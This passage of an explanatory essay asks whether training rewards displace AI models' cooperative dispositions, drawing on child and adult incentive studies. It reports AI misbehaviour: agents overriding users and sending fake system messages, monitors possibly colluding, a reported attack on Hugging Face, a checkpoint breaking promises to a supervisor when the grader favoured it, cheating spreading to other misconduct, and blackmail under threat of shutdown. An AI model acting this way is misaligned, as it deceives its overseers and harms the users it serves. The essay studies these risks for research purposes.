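To isolate the effect of the reward, an experiment could train two copies of one SFT model on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions of the same length. Both would play the same games, with and without an instruction to maximise points, and with a fixed limit on how much they could write before choosing. If only the copy trained by reinforcement learning became less cooperative, the reward would be the likely cause, but if both did, the content of the solutions would be a better explanation.

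### Generosity when nobody can retaliate

Sharing in the dictator game never raises a model's own payoff, yet most of the post-trained models that Einwiller and colleagues tested tended towards an even split. Post-training has evidently not made models stingy in every setting, and a model that free-rides over 200 rounds might still divide a sum equally when asked once.

In their experiments, a borrowed system prompt alone made several models more generous, so the effect of a prompt could easily be mistaken for an effect of training. A chatbot on a company's website may seem generous because of the company's system prompt, and the same model could behave differently through a programming interface, where the customer writes the prompt.

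Training stages are also hard to compare because base models have not been trained to treat a system prompt as instructions. If a considerate system prompt makes the post-trained version more generous but not the base version, post-training may have taught the model to follow instructions without changing its generosity. Liu and colleagues' 21 models could be tested in the dictator game with no system prompt, a considerate one and a competitive one. The results without a prompt would show whether post-training changed the usual split, and comparing them with the other results would show whether it changed how far instructions can move that split.

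In the study's trust game, the player who has already received the investor's money is in a position similar to a dictator's in the dictator game, because returning some of it in a single round brings no benefit. Cooperation in the one-shot trust game was 3.9 points lower in the Aligned versions than in the SFT versions, but this figure averages the investor with the two recipients and varies too much between models to show that generosity fell.

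### When cooperation harms others

Agents that cooperate closely can harm people outside the arrangement, as when two sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. This harm cannot occur in these games because the players are the only parties affected, so a developer who saw only the games might wrongly conclude that more cooperation is always better.

Groups of agents can fail by cooperating too little or too much. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues gave simulated users everyday tasks involving a shared resource, such as the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents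 overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

Most of the remedies that helped were changes to procedure. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. Even a cooperative agent will fail its partners if it has not read its messages, and in the food-ordering task, blocking agents from ordering until they had read theirs fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

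Concern for another agent can also conflict with an agent's duties to its user. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how often models show welfare regard, which means acting as though another model's welfare matters for its own sake. They stress that they can observe only apparent regard, since a model that comforts another may simply have learned that comforting is polite. It is also an open question whether language models have welfare to protect.

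The study tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings. In one, an agent had just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline when a second agent arrived and could not run anything. Helping meant pausing or cancelling some of the first agent's own jobs. Grok helped most often, although it almost never comforted another agent in the settings that called for comfort. Among the other models, Claude offered relatively more comfort and GPT relatively more practical help.

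Most measures of cooperation would credit an agent for giving up computing time, even though that time belonged to the user who had set the deadline. The newcomer was also sometimes dishonest. When one Kimi agent refused to give way, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system message claiming that the simulation had ended and that it should cancel its jobs. The models generally recognised such messages as tricks, but a model that trusted its partners more would have been easier to trick into giving up computing time.

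How often the models offered support depended heavily on the other agent's role. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT combined, the models comforted a subordinate agent in 43 per cent of sessions after it had received hostile comments, but supported a struggling peer in only 14 per cent. Filing a complaint about the hostile reviewer would have done more to stop the abuse, but no model filed one in more than 10 per cent of trials.

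In another setting, a user asked the model to build an experiment that might distress the model under study. Claude voiced the most concern and took the most protective measures. For example, it gave the subject a way to leave in 29 per cent of the experiments that set an impossible task, compared with 18 per cent for GPT and 2 per cent for Gemini. The prompts did not ask for such measures. Some could affect the results, since a subject that can leave may never show the behaviour the researcher wanted to study. Cassel and colleagues found no case of covert sabotage.

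Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok showed less for other copies of Grok. Averaged across settings, the gap between how a model treated its own family and how it treated others was as large as 13 points. When the recipient was another Claude, Claude acknowledged this bias in 10 per cent of its transcripts and denied it in 3 per cent, and in most it did not mention the recipient's identity. If fairness means equal treatment, a model can become less fair even as it becomes more caring on average.

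In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, cited by Cassel and colleagues, the agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers" and sometimes sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. The agents may have treated the whole group as a single self, so it is unclear whether concern for one another's welfare played any part.

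This matters most for oversight, because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and that check fails if the monitor sides with the model it is checking. Shutdown, surveillance and retraining are standard safety tools, but a model that treats them as harms to another agent may have a reason to prevent them. Cassel and colleagues say that no one has shown a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models. A direct test would give a monitor the same misconduct to review, attributed sometimes to a model from its own family and sometimes to a rival's model, and compare how often the monitor reports each.

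## How rewards change helping and sharing in people

The worry that rewards might displace an AI system's cooperative tendencies comes from research on people. A child who tidies up for sweets and stops when they run out may never have had another reason to tidy. To show that a reward displaced an existing motive, which is called crowding out, researchers must therefore find that rewarded people end up doing less than similar people who were never rewarded.

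### Toys for helpful toddlers

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether rewards make very young children less inclined to help. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and tried unsuccessfully to reach it, and the child could pick it up and hand it over. The experimenters randomly assigned the children to three groups. In the first, the adult held out a toy cube while reaching and said, "For this, you get a cube." The cubes worked a jingling machine the children had already seen. In the second, the adult thanked and praised the child, and in the third, she took the object silently.

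Children who helped five times went on to nine more trials, in which nobody received a toy or praise. The experimenters also put a musical toy in the opposite corner, so a child playing with it had to leave it to help. Thirty-six children reached this stage, 12 from each group.

| Response to earlier helping | Later trials in which the child helped |
|---|---|
| Toy | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| Nothing | 89% |

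The difference between praise and no response was not statistically significant. The toys also did not increase helping while children were still receiving them. Children in the toy group needed an average of 6.2 trials to help five times, and children who got nothing needed 6.1. Two children, both in the toy group, stopped helping altogether. The other ten averaged about 64 per cent, so these two do not explain the whole drop.

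The toys could have led some reluctant helpers to continue to the second phase when they would have dropped out of another group. But only one or two children in each group helped at least once but fewer than five times. Replacing a typical helper with a child who never helps would lower the average of a group of 12 by about 7 points, much less than the 36-point gap. The small sample is a bigger concern, because it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The second phase also immediately followed the first, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

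Warneken and Tomasello conclude that early helping is intrinsically motivated. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, where toddlers showed more happiness after giving than after receiving. However, parents surveyed for *Happily Unhelpful* (2018) ranked praise as a main motivator of their children's help, so even the "unrewarded" toddlers had probably received plenty of praise at home. That praise may partly explain why toddlers tend to help, but the toys could weaken the tendency whatever its origin.

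A limited literature search found one attempt to repeat the experiment, a degree thesis. Zapata Ramírez (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, tested four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, and used toy banknotes as the reward. All 18 children who had received banknotes helped in all nine later trials. So did 13 of the 14 praised children and 15 of the 16 who had received nothing. Rewards evidently don't always reduce helping, but helping may have been so easy here that even children with a weakened motive still helped. Warneken and Tomasello had the same problem in pilot tests, so they added the musical toys.

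### Gifts for sharing

*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) studied fairness rather than helping. A child and a puppet operated by an experimenter pulled a rope together to release four marbles. Three rolled to the child and one to the puppet, so the child could make the split even by giving one away. In the first phase, children who shared received a small gift (such as a balloon or a bracelet), praise, or a neutral reaction. Only children who shared all three times continued to the next phase.

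After that there were no more gifts. The children played the marble game again, then received three dice while the puppet got one, and finally decided how many of six stickers to give the puppet.

Ulber and colleagues ran this experiment twice, with 48 children each time. In the first study, the puppet gave the gifts and then said it would give no more, although the box was visibly full, so children who stopped sharing might have been retaliating against a stingy partner. In the second study, an adult gave the gifts and left the room during the marble and dice games, so the puppet did nothing to provoke retaliation.

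| Task after the gifts stopped | Study 1 (gifts from the puppet) | Study 2 (gifts from an adult) |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles | Rewarded children shared less than both other groups | Lower again, but short of statistical significance ($p=0.075$) |
| Dice | Rewarded children shared less than praised ones | The same |
| Stickers | Rewarded children gave fewer than praised ones | No difference in number, but rewarded children needed more prompting |

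When both studies were combined, rewarded children shared fewer marbles and fewer dice than either of the other groups. They gave away a die at one of 96 opportunities, compared with roughly 31 per cent for the other children. None of the children had been rewarded for sharing dice, so the rewards had affected more than the sharing of marbles.

The sticker result is less certain, because the drop in stickers disappeared once the puppet was no longer to blame. Ulber and colleagues suggest that the children in the second study may have hoped for another gift because the adult who had provided the earlier ones was in the room again.

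### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence from adults concerns a penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than 3 dollars) in six randomly chosen centres for parents who were ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

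The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, worked out from the published figures.

| Centres | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | All 12 weeks of the fine | Four weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose gradually to about twice its original level and stayed there after the fine ended. The counts of late parents stopped four weeks later, so the parents may have later returned to their old habits.

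*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), an unpublished follow-up, repeated the design in ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again under the fine, then rose further after the fine ended. The largest increases came from families who had already been late most often. This is easier to explain if parents were buying extra time, with those who had most use for it buying the most, than if the fine mainly made the most punctual parents feel less obliged to be on time.

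Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups there fell from about 159 a month to 96, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and had justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine grew with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these features might explain the difference from Haifa, but a comparison of two years in one town cannot separate their effects or rule out other causes.

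Before the fine, parents in Asnières were also far more punctual. Each centre had about five late pick-ups a month, while the centres in Haifa had about eight a week. If fines always destroyed parents' sense of duty, the loss would have been greater in Asnières, because parents there had more of it.

People who answer surveys about an imaginary day-care centre also say that a fine would make them late less often, and they return to their earlier answers once the fine ends. But an imaginary fine costs them nothing, and they may not foresee how a real one would change their attitude. The rise in lateness in Haifa appeared in two studies, both by the same researchers, so it deserves to be taken seriously as a possible effect of a small fine, though fines do not usually have this effect.

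### Small and large payments

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini link the day-care result to an experiment from their *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (1998). Participants received 60 shekels for taking part and then answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Some heard nothing about further payment, while others could earn 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group offered 0.10 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group that heard nothing about further payment.

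In a reanalysis of the scores quoted by Decision Science News, the median score was 24 correct answers for 0.10 shekels and 37 for 1 shekel. This difference of 13 equals the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of the 1-shekel group (28 and 41), so the size of the payment mattered about as much as ordinary differences between people.

In another experiment from the same paper, 180 pupils aged about 16 collected for charity from house to house. According to a summary by the pay consultancy Zviran, paying the pupils made them do worse, although those paid more did better than those paid less. Deschamps and Pénin describe a similar pattern in blood donation studies from the 1970s, in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered and larger payments increased it again.

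None of these results shows what happened after the payments ended. Large payments can make up for a lost motive while they continue, but they may not preserve the motive.

### Why a reward might weaken a motive

Overjustification is the oldest of the main explanations. People partly work out their own motives by looking at what they did and why they might have done it, so a child who helped and got a toy may conclude that the toy was the reason, and see no reason to help once the toys stop. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with young children who liked drawing. As Ulber and colleagues recount, children who had drawn for a promised reward later lost interest, but children who got the same reward as a surprise, and so could not have been drawing for it, did not.

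Warneken and Tomasello doubt that 20-month-olds reason about their own motives in this way. They suggest the toddlers may simply have come to see helping as a means to something better.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan emphasize control more. They argue that people want to act by their own choice, and that a reward that feels like pressure or a bribe takes away some of that choice. Children usually take praise as a sign that they did well, so it should do less harm, unless an adult uses it as pressure too. This account would also predict that giving children more choice increases sharing. Chernyak and Kushnir (2013), in *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior*, found that three- and four-year-olds shared more after they had been free to choose.

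The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue that a reward can reveal what the person offering it knows or believes. A worker may infer from a bonus that the task is dull, or that the employer doubts the worker would do it willingly. Gneezy and Rustichini apply similar reasoning to the fine. Before it, parents could not tell whether an owner would ever exclude a child for repeated lateness. Suppose that a parent values being late often at 25, that exclusion would mean a loss of 200, and that half of all owners are strict enough to impose it. The expected loss is 100, so the parent avoids being late often. An owner who responds to lateness with a fine of 10 shows that she is not one of the strict ones. Being late often is then worth 25 − 10 = 15 to the parent, and 25 once the fine ends. Parents who have learned that the owner will not exclude their child have no reason to become punctual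 again, even if their sense of duty never changed.

A sanction can also affect what people believe about each other. Deschamps and Pénin cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues on games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which sanctions reduced cooperation among players who had previously trusted one another. Players may have taken the sanction as a sign that the others had to be forced to cooperate.

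The last explanation gave the day-care paper its title. People limit how often they accept a favour, but they buy as much of a service as suits them. The fine turned the teacher's waiting into a service with a price, and parents still saw it as a service after the price fell to zero.

This can be written as a simple model. Suppose a person helps when their sense of duty $d$ is larger than the cost of helping, $c$. Any payment $m$ turns the favour into a sale and removes a fraction $k$ of the duty, so the person then helps if

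$$(1-k)\,d + m > c.$$

Let $d=5$ and $k=0.6$, and let the cost vary evenly between 0 and 10 from one occasion to the next.

| Stage | Remaining duty | Payment | Occasions on which the person helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Small payment | 2 | 1 | 30% |
| Break-even payment | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Large payment | 2 | 6 | 80% |
| After any of these payments ends | 2 | 0 | 20% |

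In the model, a payment below 3 backfires immediately, as the smallest payment did in the IQ test. A payment of 6 appears to work until it stops, after which the person helps as rarely as they would have after a payment of 1. *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, a review by Gneezy, describes both patterns. The model assumes that every payment weakens duty by the same amount and that duty never recovers, but the experiments on payment size tested neither assumption.

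### The dispute over how common the effect is

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far the effect extends. In 1999, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner published a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. They concluded that expected tangible rewards generally reduce people's interest in activities they enjoy. Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce responded in 2001 with an analysis subtitled "The Myth Continues". They argued that only some kinds of reward do harm, and that rewards can increase interest in activities people find dull.

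Some of this dispute is about which experiments to average. Suppose rewards lower later interest by 20 points in activities that people enjoy and raise it by 20 points in activities that bore them. The average change across equal numbers of both experiments would be zero, even though rewards changed interest in every one. Both sides agree that expected, tangible rewards can reduce interest in enjoyable activities and that praise does not have the same effect. They disagree mostly about rewards that depend on how well someone performs.

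Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about helping and sharing. In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello knew of only one earlier study in which rewards had undermined altruistic behaviour, so the earlier meta-analyses must rest mainly on studies of other activities.

In 2012, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed experiments on incentives and social preferences, meaning people's concern for others and for doing what is right. They found that incentives often weakened these preferences but sometimes strengthened them. Economists call the strengthening crowding in, and it corresponds to a negative $k$ in the model above. With $k=-0.2$, the payment would raise duty from 5 to 6, and the person would help on 60 per cent of occasions after the payment ended.

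Fines could have this effect where people cooperate only as long as others do. Deschamps and Pénin argue that parents come on time partly because they believe other parents do, so unpunished lateness weakens the norm. They think the scheme in Asnières may have strengthened it. But their figures cover a year when the fine was in force, so the fall in lateness could be simple deterrence. Crowding in would be evident only if parents stayed more punctual after the town abolished the fine.

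### When rewards weaken or strengthen helping

The effect of a reward probably depends most on how willing the child already was. The toddlers and three-year-olds whose helping or sharing fell had all helped or shared repeatedly beforehand, and a reward can't weaken a motive that a child doesn't have. Ulber and colleagues accept that shy or uninterested children may need rewards to get started. Hao and Du (2021), in *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, cite an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when an adult promised them a reward. That increase occurred while the reward was on offer, so helping could still have fallen later.

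The kind of reward matters too. In the experiments, children helped and shared less after an adult or a puppet had offered them objects in exchange for doing so. Praise left helping and sharing about the same, and has sometimes increased generosity. Ulber and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Grusec and Redler in which children aged five to eight gave more of their winnings to poor children if an adult had earlier praised them for giving.

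People's experience with rewards may also change the result. Zapata Ramírez describes an experiment by Fabes and colleagues in which schoolchildren sorted coloured paper for children in hospital. Rewards reduced later sorting among children whose mothers approved of using rewards, but made no notable difference among children whose mothers disapproved. If that result is reliable, an average over all the children would understate how much rewards can reduce helping in some of them.

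There is less evidence on lasting effects in adults. A small fine, imposed without consultation where the rules had been vague, was followed by lateness that continued after the fine ended. Larger incentives more often have the intended effect while they are in force, particularly if the people affected accept the reasons for them. Someone who can keep paying indefinitely may never notice that people have lost their own motive to act. The loss matters when the payments are temporary, or when people also face situations in which nobody pays them.

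## Whether rewards displace the prior dispositions of AI systems

Language models nearly always receive rewards only during training, when a company scores their answers. If those rewards crowded out a model's earlier dispositions, as toy rewards seem to have done to some toddlers' helpfulness, the loss would appear after release, when people used the model and its behavior was no longer rewarded.

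### A test for crowding out

Researchers could test whether rewards displace a model's prior dispositions with the same stages as the toddler experiment: measure fair behaviour, reward it, stop the reward and measure again. Suppose a model divides 10 coins evenly 60 per cent of the time before any reward, and 95 per cent by the end of the rewarded stage. The researchers also train a control copy for just as long on the same prompts, but never reward it for even splits.

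| Even splits at the end, rewarded copy | Even splits at the end, control copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | Learning that outlasts the reward |
| 60% | 60% | Extinction: the added fairness disappeared with the reward |
| 40% | 60% | Crowding out |
| 20% | 20% | Other training made both copies greedier |

Without a control copy, a researcher would see only the fall from 60 to 20 per cent in the last row and might attribute it to the fairness reward.

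For an AI system, "stopping the reward" can mean ending all training or continuing it without the fairness reward. If all training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and a model that split evenly 95 per cent of the time will keep doing so on the same prompts. A child can see that the toys have run out, but the model has no information that the reward has stopped unless its prompt includes it. If training continues without the fairness reward, behaviour can change in a direction that depends on the rest of the training.

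The exponential formula from the discussion of reward size gives a prediction for the second case. With a bonus $m$ for even splits and a KL penalty of strength $b$ for moving away from the original model, training settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}\,e^{m/b},$$

with $p$ the share of even splits. When $b=1$, a bonus of 2.54 brings $p$ to 95 per cent. Setting the bonus to zero brings it back to 60 per cent, which is extinction. If the developer instead penalises movement away from the rewarded copy, $p$ stays at 95 per cent. Without any penalty, the average update is zero when every split earns the same, although chance can still make the model drift. None of these versions predicts a fall below 60 per cent.

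In overjustification, a child who is given a toy for helping concludes that the toy was the reason for helping. A policy-gradient update includes no such inference about why the model acted, and in ordinary training the reward doesn't appear in the text the model reads. A model's cooperation could still fall below its starting level, but this would need some other cause.

The experiment would need roughly 1,500 decisions from each copy to reliably distinguish 60 per cent from 55 per cent. Collecting that many is easy with a language model but not feasible with a toddler. The researchers would also have to repeat the training with different random seeds.

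### Promised rewards in a prompt

Language models are trained on many accounts of people who lose interest when they are no longer paid, so a model might imitate them if a prompt offered payment and then withdrew it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) studied how five models respond to offers of this kind. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated it was to do various tasks. Repeated ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88, and models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Nahum and colleagues treat motivation as a pattern in reports and behaviour, and make no claim about inner experience.

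They then added a sentence before the task. One version promised a 1,000-dollar reward for success, another threatened punishment, and others called the effort futile or meaningless. The promise raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task it was attached to. It helped less with the work itself, since encouraging sentences improved performance for only some models. Discouraging sentences lowered effort and quality more consistently.

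These comparisons do not test crowding out in training, because the promise was only text in a prompt. Even a test that used only prompts would need to withdraw the offer. A researcher could offer a model money for even splits over ten rounds, announce that the payments had stopped, and compare its splits in the next ten rounds with those in a conversation where nobody had mentioned money.

The relevant training experiments also don't measure fair behaviour again after rewarding it and then withdrawing the reward. They provide evidence about three other effects that could be mistaken for crowding out. Later training can overwrite a disposition, a model's behaviour can come to depend on its estimate of what the grader rewards, and training a model to perform one rewarded act can change its behaviour in other situations.

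### Overwriting by a different reward

Overwriting is the simplest way for a model to lose a disposition, and it is how Piche and colleagues' models lost their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require a model to have concluded anything about why it used to cooperate.

Rewarding fairness earlier may even protect against this. Suppose a later stage of training gives a greedy split 2 more points than an even one, with $b=1$ and a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the stage. The control copy then makes even splits 17 per cent of the time, down from 60, while the copy previously rewarded for fairness makes them 72 per cent of the time, down from 95. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly found in practice that the traits they had rewarded partly survived harmful fine-tuning.

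Another weakness of the comparison with paying people is that a training reward changes the model's policy directly. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) distinguishes an incentive contract, which pays an agent for the action an employer wants, from training that changes the agent's own preferences. A toy for helping and a fine for lateness are incentives in this sense.

In Gao and Wolitzky's model, a designer prescribes an agent's actions in some situations, and the agent adopts a bias that governs its behaviour in all the others. It picks the bias that minimises a weighted average of its losses as measured by its old preferences and by its new ones. Suppose the agent takes 4 coins more than its fair share in every situation, and the designer can train it in half of them. With squared losses and equal weights, training it to take exactly its fair share leaves it taking 2 coins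 too many in the untrained half. Training it to take 0.8 coins less than its fair share cuts that excess to 1.6 coins and lowers the average squared error across all situations from 2 to 1.6. Gao and Wolitzky call this over-correction and show that it is part of the optimal training in their main case.

In Gao and Wolitzky's model, rewarded fairness spills over into more fairness, the opposite of crowding out. But the model assumes that the agent's preferences move towards the behaviour it was trained to show. Gao and Wolitzky also find that a sufficiently pessimistic designer may do best to under-correct or not train at all.

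### Dependence on beliefs about reward

A model can behave well throughout training for a reason that stops applying afterwards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

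When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a sincerely cooperative one can give identical answers. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the grader through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict invented memos, articles and transcripts until it absorbs the claims in them. The documents described what different parties wanted but not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

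Telling a model only about the grader turned out to be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the parties against each other. One copy learned that the grader preferred a feature and that another party preferred its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

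$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2},$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the first copy's answers that have the feature and $p_2$ is the second copy's share. Each logarithm is called a logit, and it keeps the measure usable when a feature is already very common or very rare. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They argue that this version had learned its role less well than the others and that the original model already favoured the grader.

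They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This training run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly adopted whichever harmless style they believed the grader preferred, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

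For the honesty test, the documents described the grader's wishes as conflicting with those of OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that was hard to finish without it.

| What the documents taught | Earlier checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
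| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 on the logit scale. The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both conditions, including the one where this meant deceiving a supervisor against the leadership's wishes. A second task, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, produced the same pattern.

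The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded task completion, but it had done so about as often before it was given any of the documents. Learning this therefore did little to make it dishonest. The large change came in the other condition, where the belief that honesty was rewarded made it keep its promise.

This resembles crowding out in one respect, because the late checkpoint's honesty depended on an expected reward. But crowding out also requires that the model was once honest for some other reason, and the experiment provides little evidence of that. Without the documents, the earlier checkpoint also broke its promise well over 40 per cent of the time. Training may have added a dependence on the grader without displacing much honesty.

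Both sets of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made models more honest, whatever behaviour the grader was said to reward. They concluded that the trend was not adequately explained by later checkpoints absorbing documents better, or by those checkpoints remembering documents more often because they reason for longer. They could not rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. The increase was weaker and less certain in two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

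The checkpoints all come from one training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe a released product. The experiment also didn't test fairness, but its method would extend easily to it, using documents in which the grader rewards even splits while users want to win as many coins as possible, and documents in which those preferences are swapped. An agent could be more or less sensitive to the grader about promises than about coins.

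### How reward-seeking could displace fairness

Training could produce real crowding out if it selected between a sincere disposition and a reward-seeking one. For example, a model's behaviour could be a mixture of the two. The sincere part splits coins evenly 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is graded. The reward-seeking part always splits them evenly when it expects a grade, but does so only 10 per cent of the time otherwise.

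| Weight on sincere and reward-seeking parts | Even splits when graded | Even splits when ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 93% | 66% |
| 30% and 70% | 97% | 34% |

Rewarding even splits in graded tasks favours the reward-seeking part of the model, because that part earns slightly more. The resulting shift in weights makes the model appear slightly fairer in graded tasks but cuts its fairness in ungraded tasks by almost half. If the control copy stays at 66 per cent, this fall would count as crowding out in the experiment at the start of this section, even though no step in the algorithm has inferred a motive.

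The shift isn't inevitable, because training could also teach the sincere part to split evenly every time, leaving the other part with no advantage. The outcome depends largely on how common each disposition is at the start and which change the network learns faster.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describes training in similar terms. In its behavioural selection model, training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes that pattern to be selected. The patterns an AI model is inclined towards beforehand also affect which one is selected. Redwood uses "motivation" as shorthand for predicting an AI model's decisions, and does not claim that the network contains a part corresponding to the word.

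### What a rewarded act is taken to mean

Rewarding one behaviour can also change others. The best-known early example of such a side effect came from training that used no reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that in 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave dangerous advice and recommended crime in unrelated conversations.

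Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect when a model discovers how to cheat on its tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) that training on open cheating increases misconduct on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes the cheating as permitted. The reward still favours cheating, but the permission is meant to keep it from being an act of disobedience. This reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct.

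The mixture model suggests why a change of wording could matter so much. If $w_k$ is the weight on disposition $k$ and $\pi_k(a)$ is the probability that it produces action $a$, the gradient for that disposition's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{w_k\,\pi_k(a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(a)}-w_k.$$

The fraction is the disposition's share of responsibility for the action. Suppose a careless disposition has a weight of 10 per cent and cheats half the time, while a considerate one has a weight of 90 per cent and cheats 2 per cent of the time. The careless disposition then accounts for about 74 per cent of the cheating. Rewarding an act of cheating raises the careless disposition's weight in proportion to 0.74 − 0.10 = 0.64, and the model becomes more careless everywhere.

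If the prompt permits the shortcut, the considerate disposition may also take it half the time, just as the careless one does. The careless disposition then accounts for 10 per cent of the cheating, the same as its share of the mix, so the gradient on that mix is zero. The arithmetic matches Bayes' rule for updating a belief on evidence, so a training update can have the same effect as inferring a disposition from behaviour. A real network may not divide into dispositions this neatly.

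Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that inoculation prompting can let a model with aligned motivations earn close to the highest available reward. When the rules forbid a shortcut that increases reward, a model that obeys them earns less than one that breaks them. Inoculation prompting removes this disadvantage by permitting the shortcut.

Inoculation is only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026) for evidence that inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways. One foreseeable problem is that a model may learn to misbehave whenever a prompt seems to allow it, including a prompt written by a user.

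Cheating also doesn't always spread so widely. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests unrelated to grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the refusals could fail when a prompt said the model would be graded and the grader was plainly visible.

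That pattern is better explained by a disposition that depends on the presence of a grader than by a general change of character. A company could therefore test such a model thoroughly in ordinary conversation and miss the problem. A fairness test would need versions with and without signs of grading, because either alone might give a misleading result.

What a model learns before the rewarded act can also matter. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports a study by Chloe Li and colleagues in which two identical models learned the same preferences about cheese. One had first read documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. Afterwards the first leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in fields such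 as art and fashion.

In a more serious test, an agent facing shutdown could resort to blackmail or espionage. Training one model on explanations of the intended values before fine-tuning cut its misconduct from 54 to 7 per cent, while a method developed by OpenAI cut it only to 14 per cent. The training used documents and examples but no rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning. The result suggests a similar experiment on fairness, in which models learn the same even splits after being given different explanations, such as respect for the partner or avoidance of complaints. Researchers could then compare how the models treat a partner who can't complain.

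### Measuring the pressures on a trait

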